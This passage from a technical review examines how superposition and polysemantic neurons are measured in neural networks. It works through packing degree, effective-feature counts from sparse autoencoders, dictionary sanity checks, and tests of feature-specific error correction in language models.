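*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) changes the formula by using the squared length of w_i in the numerator instead of its fourth power. The two versions agree when every column has length 1, but they can differ greatly otherwise. For example, if a two-dimensional layer has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001), the changed formula gives the third feature almost exactly 1, as if it had its own dimension, while Scherlis and colleagues' formula gives it almost 0.

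*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* concludes that column lengths need a separate check. This also applies to the original formula, which assigns a capacity of 1 even to a very short column if it is orthogonal to all the others.

### Packing degree

Shi and colleagues introduced the packing degree to count features that a decoder can recover. They take the largest set of features in which each feature overlaps at least one other and a single decoder recovers them all within a chosen tolerance. The packing degree is the size of that set divided by m.

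In code A no features overlap, so the packing degree is 0. Code B has five features in four dimensions, but only the antipodal pair belongs to the set, because French, dogs and recipes overlap nothing. Code B's packing degree is therefore 2/4 = 0.5. A packing degree above 1 shows that a layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions, but a value below 1 does not rule this out.

Tilting the French and recipe directions very slightly toward the dog direction raises the packing degree of code B from 0.5 to 1.25, because all five features then overlap at least one other. The features are still as easy to recover as before. A similar tilt raises the packing degree of code A from 0 to as much as 1. Without the overlap condition, the measure would be 1 for code A and 1.25 for code B, provided the features are sparse enough.

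The packing degree also depends on the decoder and the data. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the tolerance is 5%, a ReLU decoder can recover the antipodal pair when p is below about 4.8%. A linear decoder can never recover the pair, so the packing degree of code B is 0 for linear decoders.

| Measure | Code A, before → after rotation | Code B, before → after rotation | Main dependence besides the list of features |
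|---|---|---|---|
| share of polysemantic neurons | 100% → 0% | 25% → 100% | neuron axes and cutoff |
| squared column lengths, divided by m | 1 → 1 | 1.25 → 1.25 | scale of W |
| participation ratio, divided by m | 1 → 1 | 1.25 → 1.25 | relative column lengths |
| average capacity | 1 → 1 | 0.8 → 0.8 | angles and relative column lengths |
| packing degree | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | which directions overlap, decoder, tolerance and data |

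The rotation in the table gives each feature in code A its own neuron. It changes only the share of polysemantic neurons.

Shi and colleagues also define the superposition benefit, which measures how much sharing dimensions improves reconstruction. It is the error of the best code with orthogonal directions and the same width, minus the error of the code being measured. With four dimensions and p = 1%, the best orthogonal code stores four of code B's features exactly and outputs the average for the fifth, with a mean squared error of 0.0099. Code B has a total error of about 0.0002, so its benefit is 0.0097. That benefit falls to zero if the decoder must be linear or if each feature is present half the time, while code A's benefit is always zero.

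### Effective features

All these measures require W. For networks where W is unknown, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer represents.

They first run many inputs through the autoencoder and add up how strongly each dictionary entry is active. Dividing by the total for all entries gives each entry's share of the activity, p_i. They then calculate the entropy of these shares and take its exponential:

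F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

This measure of superposition is F, the number of effective features, divided by the number of neurons. If k entries are equally active, F is k. If one entry accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1.

With an ideal autoencoder that has one entry per feature, and with equally active features, the measure is 1 for code A and 1.25 for code B. Rotating the layer doesn't change the measure if the autoencoder's dictionary rotates too, because reconstruction error depends only on lengths and the sparsity penalty depends only on the entries' strengths. But the scale of the activations affects the measure when the penalty is fixed.

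Bereska and colleagues need a dictionary because it can have more than m entries. Counting the directions in which the activations vary would be simpler, but it could never reveal more than m features, because h has only m coordinates and its covariance matrix therefore has at most m nonzero eigenvalues.

### How rare features lower the count

Suppose "rhymes" and "cites a statute" are each a tenth as active as the other features in code B. The five activities are 1, 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, so their shares are 31.25% for each of the first three and 3.125% for each of the last two. The entropy is about 1.31 and F is about 3.70. Dividing F by the number of neurons, four, gives 0.92, which suggests no superposition, although the layer represents five features in four dimensions. The measure falls below 1 whenever the two features that share a neuron are each less than about 17% as active as the others.

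Bereska and colleagues regard this discounting as an advantage because rare features carry less information. In their example, a network has 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones. If the layer had 100 neurons, their measure would be 0.5, while n/m would be 10. However, rare features are the ones a network can most easily store in superposition, so the measure gives the least weight to the features that matter most for measuring superposition.

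F is better understood as a measure of how evenly activity is spread across the dictionary. They interpret it as the minimum number of neurons that could store the features without interference, and appeal to Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem concerns how briefly one can record which of several outcomes occurred. Avoiding interference requires orthogonal directions, and five features that can vary independently need five such directions, however rare the features are.

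The measure can also exceed 1 without superposition. Suppose one neuron stores a single feature that can be positive or negative, such as how formal a text is relative to the average. The autoencoder needs one entry for each sign because its ReLU outputs cannot be negative. If both entries are equally active, F is 2, so the measure is 2 even though the layer has only one feature and one neuron.

### Validation on toy networks

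To test their measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values directly from each network's weights, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 dictionary entries on its activations. The values from the autoencoder correlated with the reference values at 0.94. The squared-length measure, applied to the autoencoder's weights, gave values of only 0.1 to 0.7, where the expected range was 1 to 4.

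This is good evidence that the measure can rank toy networks by superposition, but weaker evidence that its values are right, because a measure that always gave twice the true value would correlate perfectly with it. The features within each network were also equally sparse, so the test did not cover networks in which some features are much rarer than others.

### Programs that resist compression

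Bereska and colleagues also studied transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some were trained in the usual way, and others came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into transformer weights. The researchers then compressed the residual stream into fewer and fewer dimensions.

The compiled network for reversing sequences began with 45 dimensions and had about 0.3 effective features per dimension. Compression raised this ratio toward 1. With further compression, the number of effective features fell along with the number of dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed. Both compiled and trained networks settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting.

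The researchers suggest that these tasks don't allow superposition because their features are active on most inputs. A ratio of 1 or less would not show this by itself, since the ratio can miss rare features. The collapse in performance is stronger evidence, because it suggests the networks had no spare dimensions.

### Dropout and shared neurons

Marshall and Kirchner's theory predicts that dropout makes networks spread features over more neurons, so more features should share each neuron. If polysemanticity and superposition were the same thing, dropout should also increase superposition.

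Bereska and colleagues found the opposite in small networks trained on parity tasks, which ask whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 90%, the number of effective features fell by up to half, and it fell more in narrow networks than in wide ones. They propose that redundant copies leave less room for other features.

This explanation is plausible, but they report no measurement of polysemanticity in these networks, and the experiment cannot show whether the number of features per neuron rises or falls. If dropout halves the number of features while each feature spreads over three times as many neurons, the number of features per neuron rises by half, but if each feature spreads over only 1.5 times as many, it falls by a quarter.

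Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some of the drop in effective features may be due to the networks learning less rather than storing the same knowledge more redundantly.

### Adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues tested whether training image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks reduces superposition, as might be expected if superposition makes networks vulnerable to such attacks. The training increased the number of effective features to as much as twice the original level on tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them.

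These results count against the simple prediction, but F can change even if the number of feature directions doesn't. For example, if adversarial training made rare features more active, F would rise even if W stayed the same. A direct test would need to separate changes in feature activity from changes in the directions.

### Four counts for one layer

The uncertainty is much larger in language models. Bereska and colleagues applied their measure to Pythia-70M using existing sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary entries for 512 dimensions. Their results for one MLP layer give several possible counts:

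| Count | Number | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| dictionary entries | 32,768 | 64 |
| entries that became active | 21,000 | 41 |
| effective features, according to a figure caption | 10,000 | 20 |
| effective features, according to the text | 5,600 | 11 |

The text and the caption differ by almost a factor of two. The text also gives the layer's compression as 20-fold, which agrees with the caption but not with the text's count of 5,600.

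The ratio also depends on the choice of dimension. The autoencoder takes as input the 512 numbers that the MLP layer writes to the residual stream, not the activations of the layer's 2,048 neurons. Dividing 5,600 by 2,048 instead of 512 would give 2.7 instead of 11. The residual stream does not give those 512 coordinates a special role, so we can infer little from the result about the polysemanticity of the MLP neurons.

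Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare networks, not as a literal count of features. Comparisons work best when the autoencoders have the same design and training, and when differences in how often features occur cannot explain the result.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary can turn one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one entry for dogs, while a larger one has separate entries for poodles, terriers, sheepdogs and hounds. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores French and dogs, and each accounts for half the activity. With one entry for each, F is 2. If the dog entry splits into four equally active ones, F rises to 4 and the measure doubles from 1 to 2, although the layer has not changed.

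The sparsity penalty can encourage splitting. The earlier layer of six neurons sorted books by three languages and three genres. A dictionary with six entries can represent a French crime novel by activating "French" and "crime" at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. A dictionary with nine entries can represent the same novel by activating a single "French crime" entry, with direction (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)/√2, at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every book exactly, but the nine-entry dictionary has a lower penalty if every dictionary direction has length 1 and the penalty is proportional to total strength.

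If the nine kinds of books are equally common, the first dictionary has six effective features and the second has nine. Bereska and colleagues' measure is then 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Good reconstruction and a low penalty do not show which list of features the network uses.

Bereska and colleagues tested how dictionary size affects the number of effective features measured in a network with 64 hidden neurons trained on three parity tasks. They varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the size of the layer. When the coefficient of the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or 1, the number of effective features leveled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, the number kept growing across all the sizes they tested, which they attribute to splitting. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

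A plateau shows that adding entries no longer changes the count much, but the count can still depend on the penalty. A stable count may also be wrong, because autoencoders can merge two features into one entry, miss features, or learn entries that play no part in the network's computation. So neither the size of the dictionary nor the number of active entries is a count of the network's features.

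### When every token is a feature

Another way to avoid estimating features is to choose them in advance. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treat each token in a language model's vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is the corresponding row of the output head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. They conclude that language models are in "strong superposition", meaning that the models represent all these features in overlapping directions.

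Their larger aim was to explain why wider models have lower loss. In their toy model, loss in the strong superposition regime falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, because the average squared overlap between feature directions is also about 1/m. In real language models, they estimated that the part of the loss that depends on width falls as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). Doubling the width would reduce this part by about 47%, close to the 50% that the toy model predicts.

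Their classification of language models is supported by the output head having nonzero rows and far more rows than dimensions. But an untrained model with random weights would also meet both conditions. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. If every token with a nonzero row counts as a represented feature, n/m is about 65 before training starts. A tokenizer with twice as many tokens would double the ratio without changing what the model has learned.

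The size of the overlaps is not conclusive either. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared inner product of exactly 1/m. If the axes are chosen so that the first vector lies along one of them, the inner product is one coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/m. A random output head would therefore be expected to give an average near 1/m.

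An average overlap of 1/m is also close to the lowest possible when there are many more tokens than dimensions. For the GPT-2 example, the minimum for unit vectors is 0.00128, and 1/m is 0.00130. An overlap near 1/m rules out a head whose rows are mostly bunched together, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a separate feature for each token.

Suppose a vocabulary contains 1,000 words, each in four forms: with or without a capital letter, and with or without a leading space. A model could build all 4,000 rows from 1,002 orthogonal directions, one for each word, one for the capital and one for the space. A head with 1,002 dimensions can represent these features without superposition. If we count each token as a feature instead, the same head has about four features per dimension.

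The average overlap would not reveal the difference. If the word directions have length 1 and the other two have length 0.1, the average squared cosine between rows is about 0.0008, compared with 1/m = 0.0010. A histogram of the overlaps would be more informative, because most pairs of rows would be nearly orthogonal but different forms of the same word would be almost parallel.

Liu and colleagues themselves call the mapping from tokens to features naive. Their scaling result could still be correct, since a model's output depends on how it arranges its token vectors. Shi and colleagues conclude that the similar exponents support a particular interpretation of the output head, but do not identify why loss falls with width throughout the network. A stronger test would change the overlaps while keeping the width fixed, and check whether the loss changes as the theory predicts.

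## Tests that separate the two in trained networks

In a layer with superposition, no set of axes gives every feature its own axis. Researchers can therefore test whether superposition explains a layer's polysemantic neurons. They can look for axes that separate the features better than the neurons do, for features that several neurons share, or for more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions.

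### Looking for better axes

Two standard methods find complete sets of axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations are as far from Gaussian as possible, and these directions need not be orthogonal.

PCA can fail even when a rotation would give every feature its own axis. In code A, four neurons each respond to all four features. If each feature independently has value 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA cannot identify the feature directions. ICA can find them because kurtosis is about 98 along a feature direction and about 27 along a neuron axis. A dictionary that beats PCA but not ICA is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

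Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared both methods with a sparse autoencoder that had twice as many directions as the residual stream of Pythia-70M has dimensions. They scored 150 directions from each method by automated explanation. In early layers, the autoencoder's directions scored far higher than those from PCA, ICA, the neuron axes or random choice. But ICA did about as well in layer 4, and in the final layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage. ICA was also trained on only about 4 million activations, while the autoencoders were typically trained on 5 to 50 million.

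The early-layer advantage doesn't show that the stream has more features than dimensions. When Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders with fewer directions than dimensions, those directions were just as interpretable, so the high scores came from which directions the autoencoder found rather than how many. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but splitting features into narrower ones can also improve reconstruction. The small dictionaries don't count against superposition either, since they may have found only the most common features.

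MLP layers suit this test better because their neuron axes are meaningful. In these layers, the autoencoder also found many directions more interpretable than the neurons, but many of its dictionary entries never became active. In some dictionaries with twice as many entries as the layer had neurons, fewer than half the entries were active enough to score. That left fewer usable directions than neurons, so these dictionaries cannot show that the layer needed more directions than it had neurons.

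Bricken and colleagues trained much larger dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 entries, on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They concentrated on a dictionary with 4,096 entries. They used more entries than neurons because they already believed that the layer was in superposition, so the dictionary's size was not a result.

More recent work suggests that some of a large dictionary's success comes from the neurons themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two autoencoders with 262,144 entries each, trained from different random starts on the output of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B. About 4.4% of the entries closely matched the direction in which a single neuron writes to the output, and these accounted for 19% of the activity. 83% of these entries reappeared in the second autoencoder, compared with 1.2% of the others.

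An MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as output dimensions, and each neuron writes to the output in its own direction. A dictionary of the output can therefore need more entries than dimensions just to recover the neurons, which are a complete set of axes one step earlier. The roughly 3,000 entries that reappeared without matching a neuron are the best candidates for features that the neurons miss.

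*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that nobody knows how much sparse autoencoders improve on neurons for tracing circuits, because recent studies have left out the comparison. It finds that a given circuit involves relatively few neurons, though still too many for a person to interpret easily. Neurons are therefore a better alternative to sparse autoencoders than researchers had assumed. However, a circuit can use few neurons even if each of them is polysemantic.

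If a complete set of axes worked as well as any larger dictionary, superposition would be unnecessary as an explanation. No one has found such a set for a whole language model, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because PCA, ICA and small autoencoders could all miss it.

### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues looked for features that several polysemantic neurons represent together. They used 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different when they appear separately. A language model receives the two words as separate tokens, so an early layer has to combine them.

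The researchers searched the Pythia models for neurons that fire on compounds such as "social security" but not on either word when it is paired with a different one. For each compound, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. On ordinary text, however, the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on the compound. For one neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest examples from ten billion tokens contained German words beginning with "Schönhe".

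No single neuron was specific to "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons in one layer separated it almost perfectly from everything else in the data. The sum works because all three neurons respond to this phrase and share few other triggers. For example, suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on its other triggers, and no two neurons share any of those other triggers. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for any other phrase.

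A feature can also need several neurons because it is a union of narrower features. An "athlete" feature, for example, could be made up of separate neurons for different sports, only one of which fires for a typical athlete. The three "social security" neurons all fire together on that phrase, which rules out a union.

Neurons that fire together for one input may each represent a simpler feature. For example, neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player" would all fire for a living female soccer player, even if each neuron were monosemantic. This explanation is unlikely for "social security", because the three neurons that fire for it also respond to so many unrelated phrases.

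The test also cannot rule out a rotation. In code A, the four neurons' activations add up to 2 for a French text and to 0 for a text with any one of the other features. The sum of these polysemantic neurons therefore isolates French perfectly, even though the layer has only four features in four dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive directions from randomly chosen axes. The neurons identified the compounds better. This is good evidence that the features do not lie at arbitrary angles to the neuron axes, but features can also share neurons by chance or because the network needs an intermediate quantity.

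The remaining step is to show that there are more features than neurons. The researchers argued for this but did not measure it. They tested 21 compounds, while even the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. They argued that internet text contains an enormous number of phrases worth recognizing, and that GPT-3 can probably recognize more people's names than it has neurons, which number roughly five million. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many names any one layer represents, or how many of them the model builds from separate features for first names and surnames.

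They also found indirect evidence of superposition in the weights. In their idealized model, a layer that detects many phrases in superposition needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless enough of its input matches. The first quarter of the MLP layers showed this pattern most clearly. But a neuron that computes ReLU(French + dog − 1) also needs a negative bias, even in a layer without superposition. The pattern could therefore arise simply because early layers detect many combinations of words.

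In middle layers, the same method found neurons that seem to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, and barely changed the loss on other contexts. The researchers stress that they could not prove these neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

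Their probes could also help estimate how many neurons each feature uses, which studying neurons one at a time cannot reveal. As the researchers let a probe for a compound use more neurons, its loss fell steadily and then leveled off. They suggest that the number of neurons at which the loss leveled off may indicate how many the model uses for the feature.

### Millions of dictionary entries

A more direct approach is to compare the number of features a layer represents with its width. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known large dictionaries by training three sparse autoencoders on the middle of the residual stream in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Some entries, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to a concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had seen only text.

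| Dictionary entries | Entries that never fired in 10 million tokens | Entries that fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of entries per dimension. If the stream had 20,000 dimensions, the largest dictionary would have almost 600 active entries per dimension.

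The number of active entries grew more than elevenfold as the researchers enlarged the dictionary, while the model stayed the same, so at least part of the count reflects the size of the dictionary. The count would be overwhelming evidence of superposition if each entry were a separate feature of the model, but some convincing entries do not show that millions of others are equally real. Templeton and colleagues began by assuming superposition, and they acknowledge that they lack rigorous ways to check whether their features capture the model's computations.

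Their result also says little about polysemantic neurons, because it concerns the residual stream, where the architecture gives the coordinates no special role.

### Dictionaries for random networks

If interpretable dictionary entries show what a network has learned, a network with random weights should not produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on versions of it with random weights, then scored the entries by automated explanation.

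In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found one in their smaller models, but the difference was smaller in larger ones. Scores fell almost to chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

The random networks may still have had superposition. Even random token vectors must overlap when there are far more tokens than dimensions. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve this structure, which an autoencoder could then recover. The features would be real but would come from the input, not from anything the network had learned.

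In trained networks, however, dictionary entries in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Most entries in random networks continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. A count of learned features should therefore exclude those that a random network also produces.

### Dictionaries that barely learn

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed its dictionary directions at random values. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

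The restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones on Gemma-2-2B: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting concepts with single dictionary entries, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts in the model. These scores are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found the model's own features, or how many there are.

However, the less restricted version has considerable freedom. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Fully fixed directions did worse on some measures. In one comparison they explained 58% of the variance, while directions that could move a little explained 79% and ordinary ones 85%.

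Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but the best type recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features.

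Dividing the number of dictionary entries by the number of dimensions would have given the data's true ratio of 32 features per dimension, but only because the experimenters had chosen the correct dictionary size. Most of the entries did not match any feature.

The geometry of a dictionary can distinguish trained networks from random ones even when these scores do not. Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on the language model SmolLM2-135M with autoencoders trained in the same way on a random version of the model. For the random version, the interference under the best linear readout was 0.4 to 0.7% above the theoretical minimum. For the trained model, it was higher in all ten layers, by an amount that varied between layers. This result comes from a single pair of models.

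The number of features can't be inferred from that mark. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dictionary made of several copies of the same orthogonal axes reaches the minimum exactly. With four copies, the dictionary has four entries per dimension, but no decoder can tell which of the identical entries is active. Counting features therefore requires checking that each one can be recovered separately.

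### Pushing activations along feature directions

A network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress interference without suppressing real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) reasoned in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that such a network should respond more strongly to a push along one feature direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

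One experiment turned a language model's residual stream activation vector toward a chosen direction early in the model and measured the effect near the end. Small turns had little effect. The experiment measured how far the vector had to turn toward each direction before the effect crossed a threshold, and then did the same for mixtures of two directions.

Suppose a push of size 1 is just enough along either direction alone. The researchers modeled a mixture with components a and b as crossing the threshold when

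a^p + b^p = 1.

If p is 2, only the size of the push matters, so mixtures are as effective as pure directions. If p is greater than 2, mixtures must be larger to have the same effect. At p = 2.3, for example, an equal mixture must be about 5% larger than a push along one direction. If each direction had an independent threshold, it would have to be 41% larger.

The researchers tested several kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. Their main candidates for features were differences between the average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

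| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| sparse autoencoder entries | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched prompts held in five other language models. As the researchers rotated these directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. In a toy network with 4 to 16 times as many known features as neurons, p was between 3 and 3.4. It dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true feature directions. The values in language models may therefore be low because the candidate directions are imperfect.

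This is good evidence that the models treat the candidate directions differently from mixtures of them, but much weaker evidence that there are more features than dimensions. The researchers argue that p = 2 would rule out the kind of error correction that superposition needs. When p = 2, the response to a push v depends on v only through vᵀAv, where A is an m-by-m matrix. A has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so it cannot favor more than m feature directions over all their mixtures.

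But p can exceed 2 without superposition. Suppose two features have a neuron each, and activations below 0.5 have no effect on the next layer. A push along either axis has an effect once its size reaches 0.5, while an equal mixture of the two must reach 0.71. The features have independent thresholds even though each has its own dimension. The main experiment used 33 directions from matched prompts, and the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so those directions could each have their own axis too.

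Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also note that the models' resistance to small pushes might be a general kind of robustness instead of error correction. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest p turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features. A high p is therefore not sufficient for a direction to be a feature, though it may be necessary.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

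A decisive experiment would need to find only one set of features whose directions span fewer dimensions than the set has members, not every feature in the layer. In an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, any 2,049 features would be enough. Three features in one plane would also be enough in principle, but small errors in the estimated directions can make dependent directions look independent. A set with more features than the layer has neurons avoids this problem.

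The researchers would have to fix the list of features before counting, and show that the features can vary separately. Otherwise they could inflate the count by listing conjunctions such as "French crime" alongside "French" and "crime". They can test whether the features vary separately by using combinations left out of the data, like Polish poetry in the earlier example.

A single decoder would then have to recover every feature on the list to a stated accuracy, as Shi and colleagues require in their definition of superposition. The decoder should also be no more powerful than the network's next layer, because a stronger one might recover features that the network itself cannot access, a concern Bricken and colleagues raised. To show that the network uses the features, the researchers would have to change each one and check that the model's behavior changes as predicted. They would also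 have to repeat the whole procedure on a random network, and again with a frozen dictionary, and count far fewer features in both cases.

Such an experiment could establish superposition, but not how much of the layer's polysemanticity is due to it. To measure that, researchers could train versions of the network with increasingly wide layers. If a shortage of dimensions is the cause, polysemantic neurons should largely disappear once the layer has at least as many dimensions as features. If chance collisions are the cause, their number should fall only gradually, roughly in inverse proportion to the layer's width. If the cause is only that the features lie at an angle to the neuron axes, extra width should make little difference. A wider network may also learn more features, so the researchers would have to recount them at every width.
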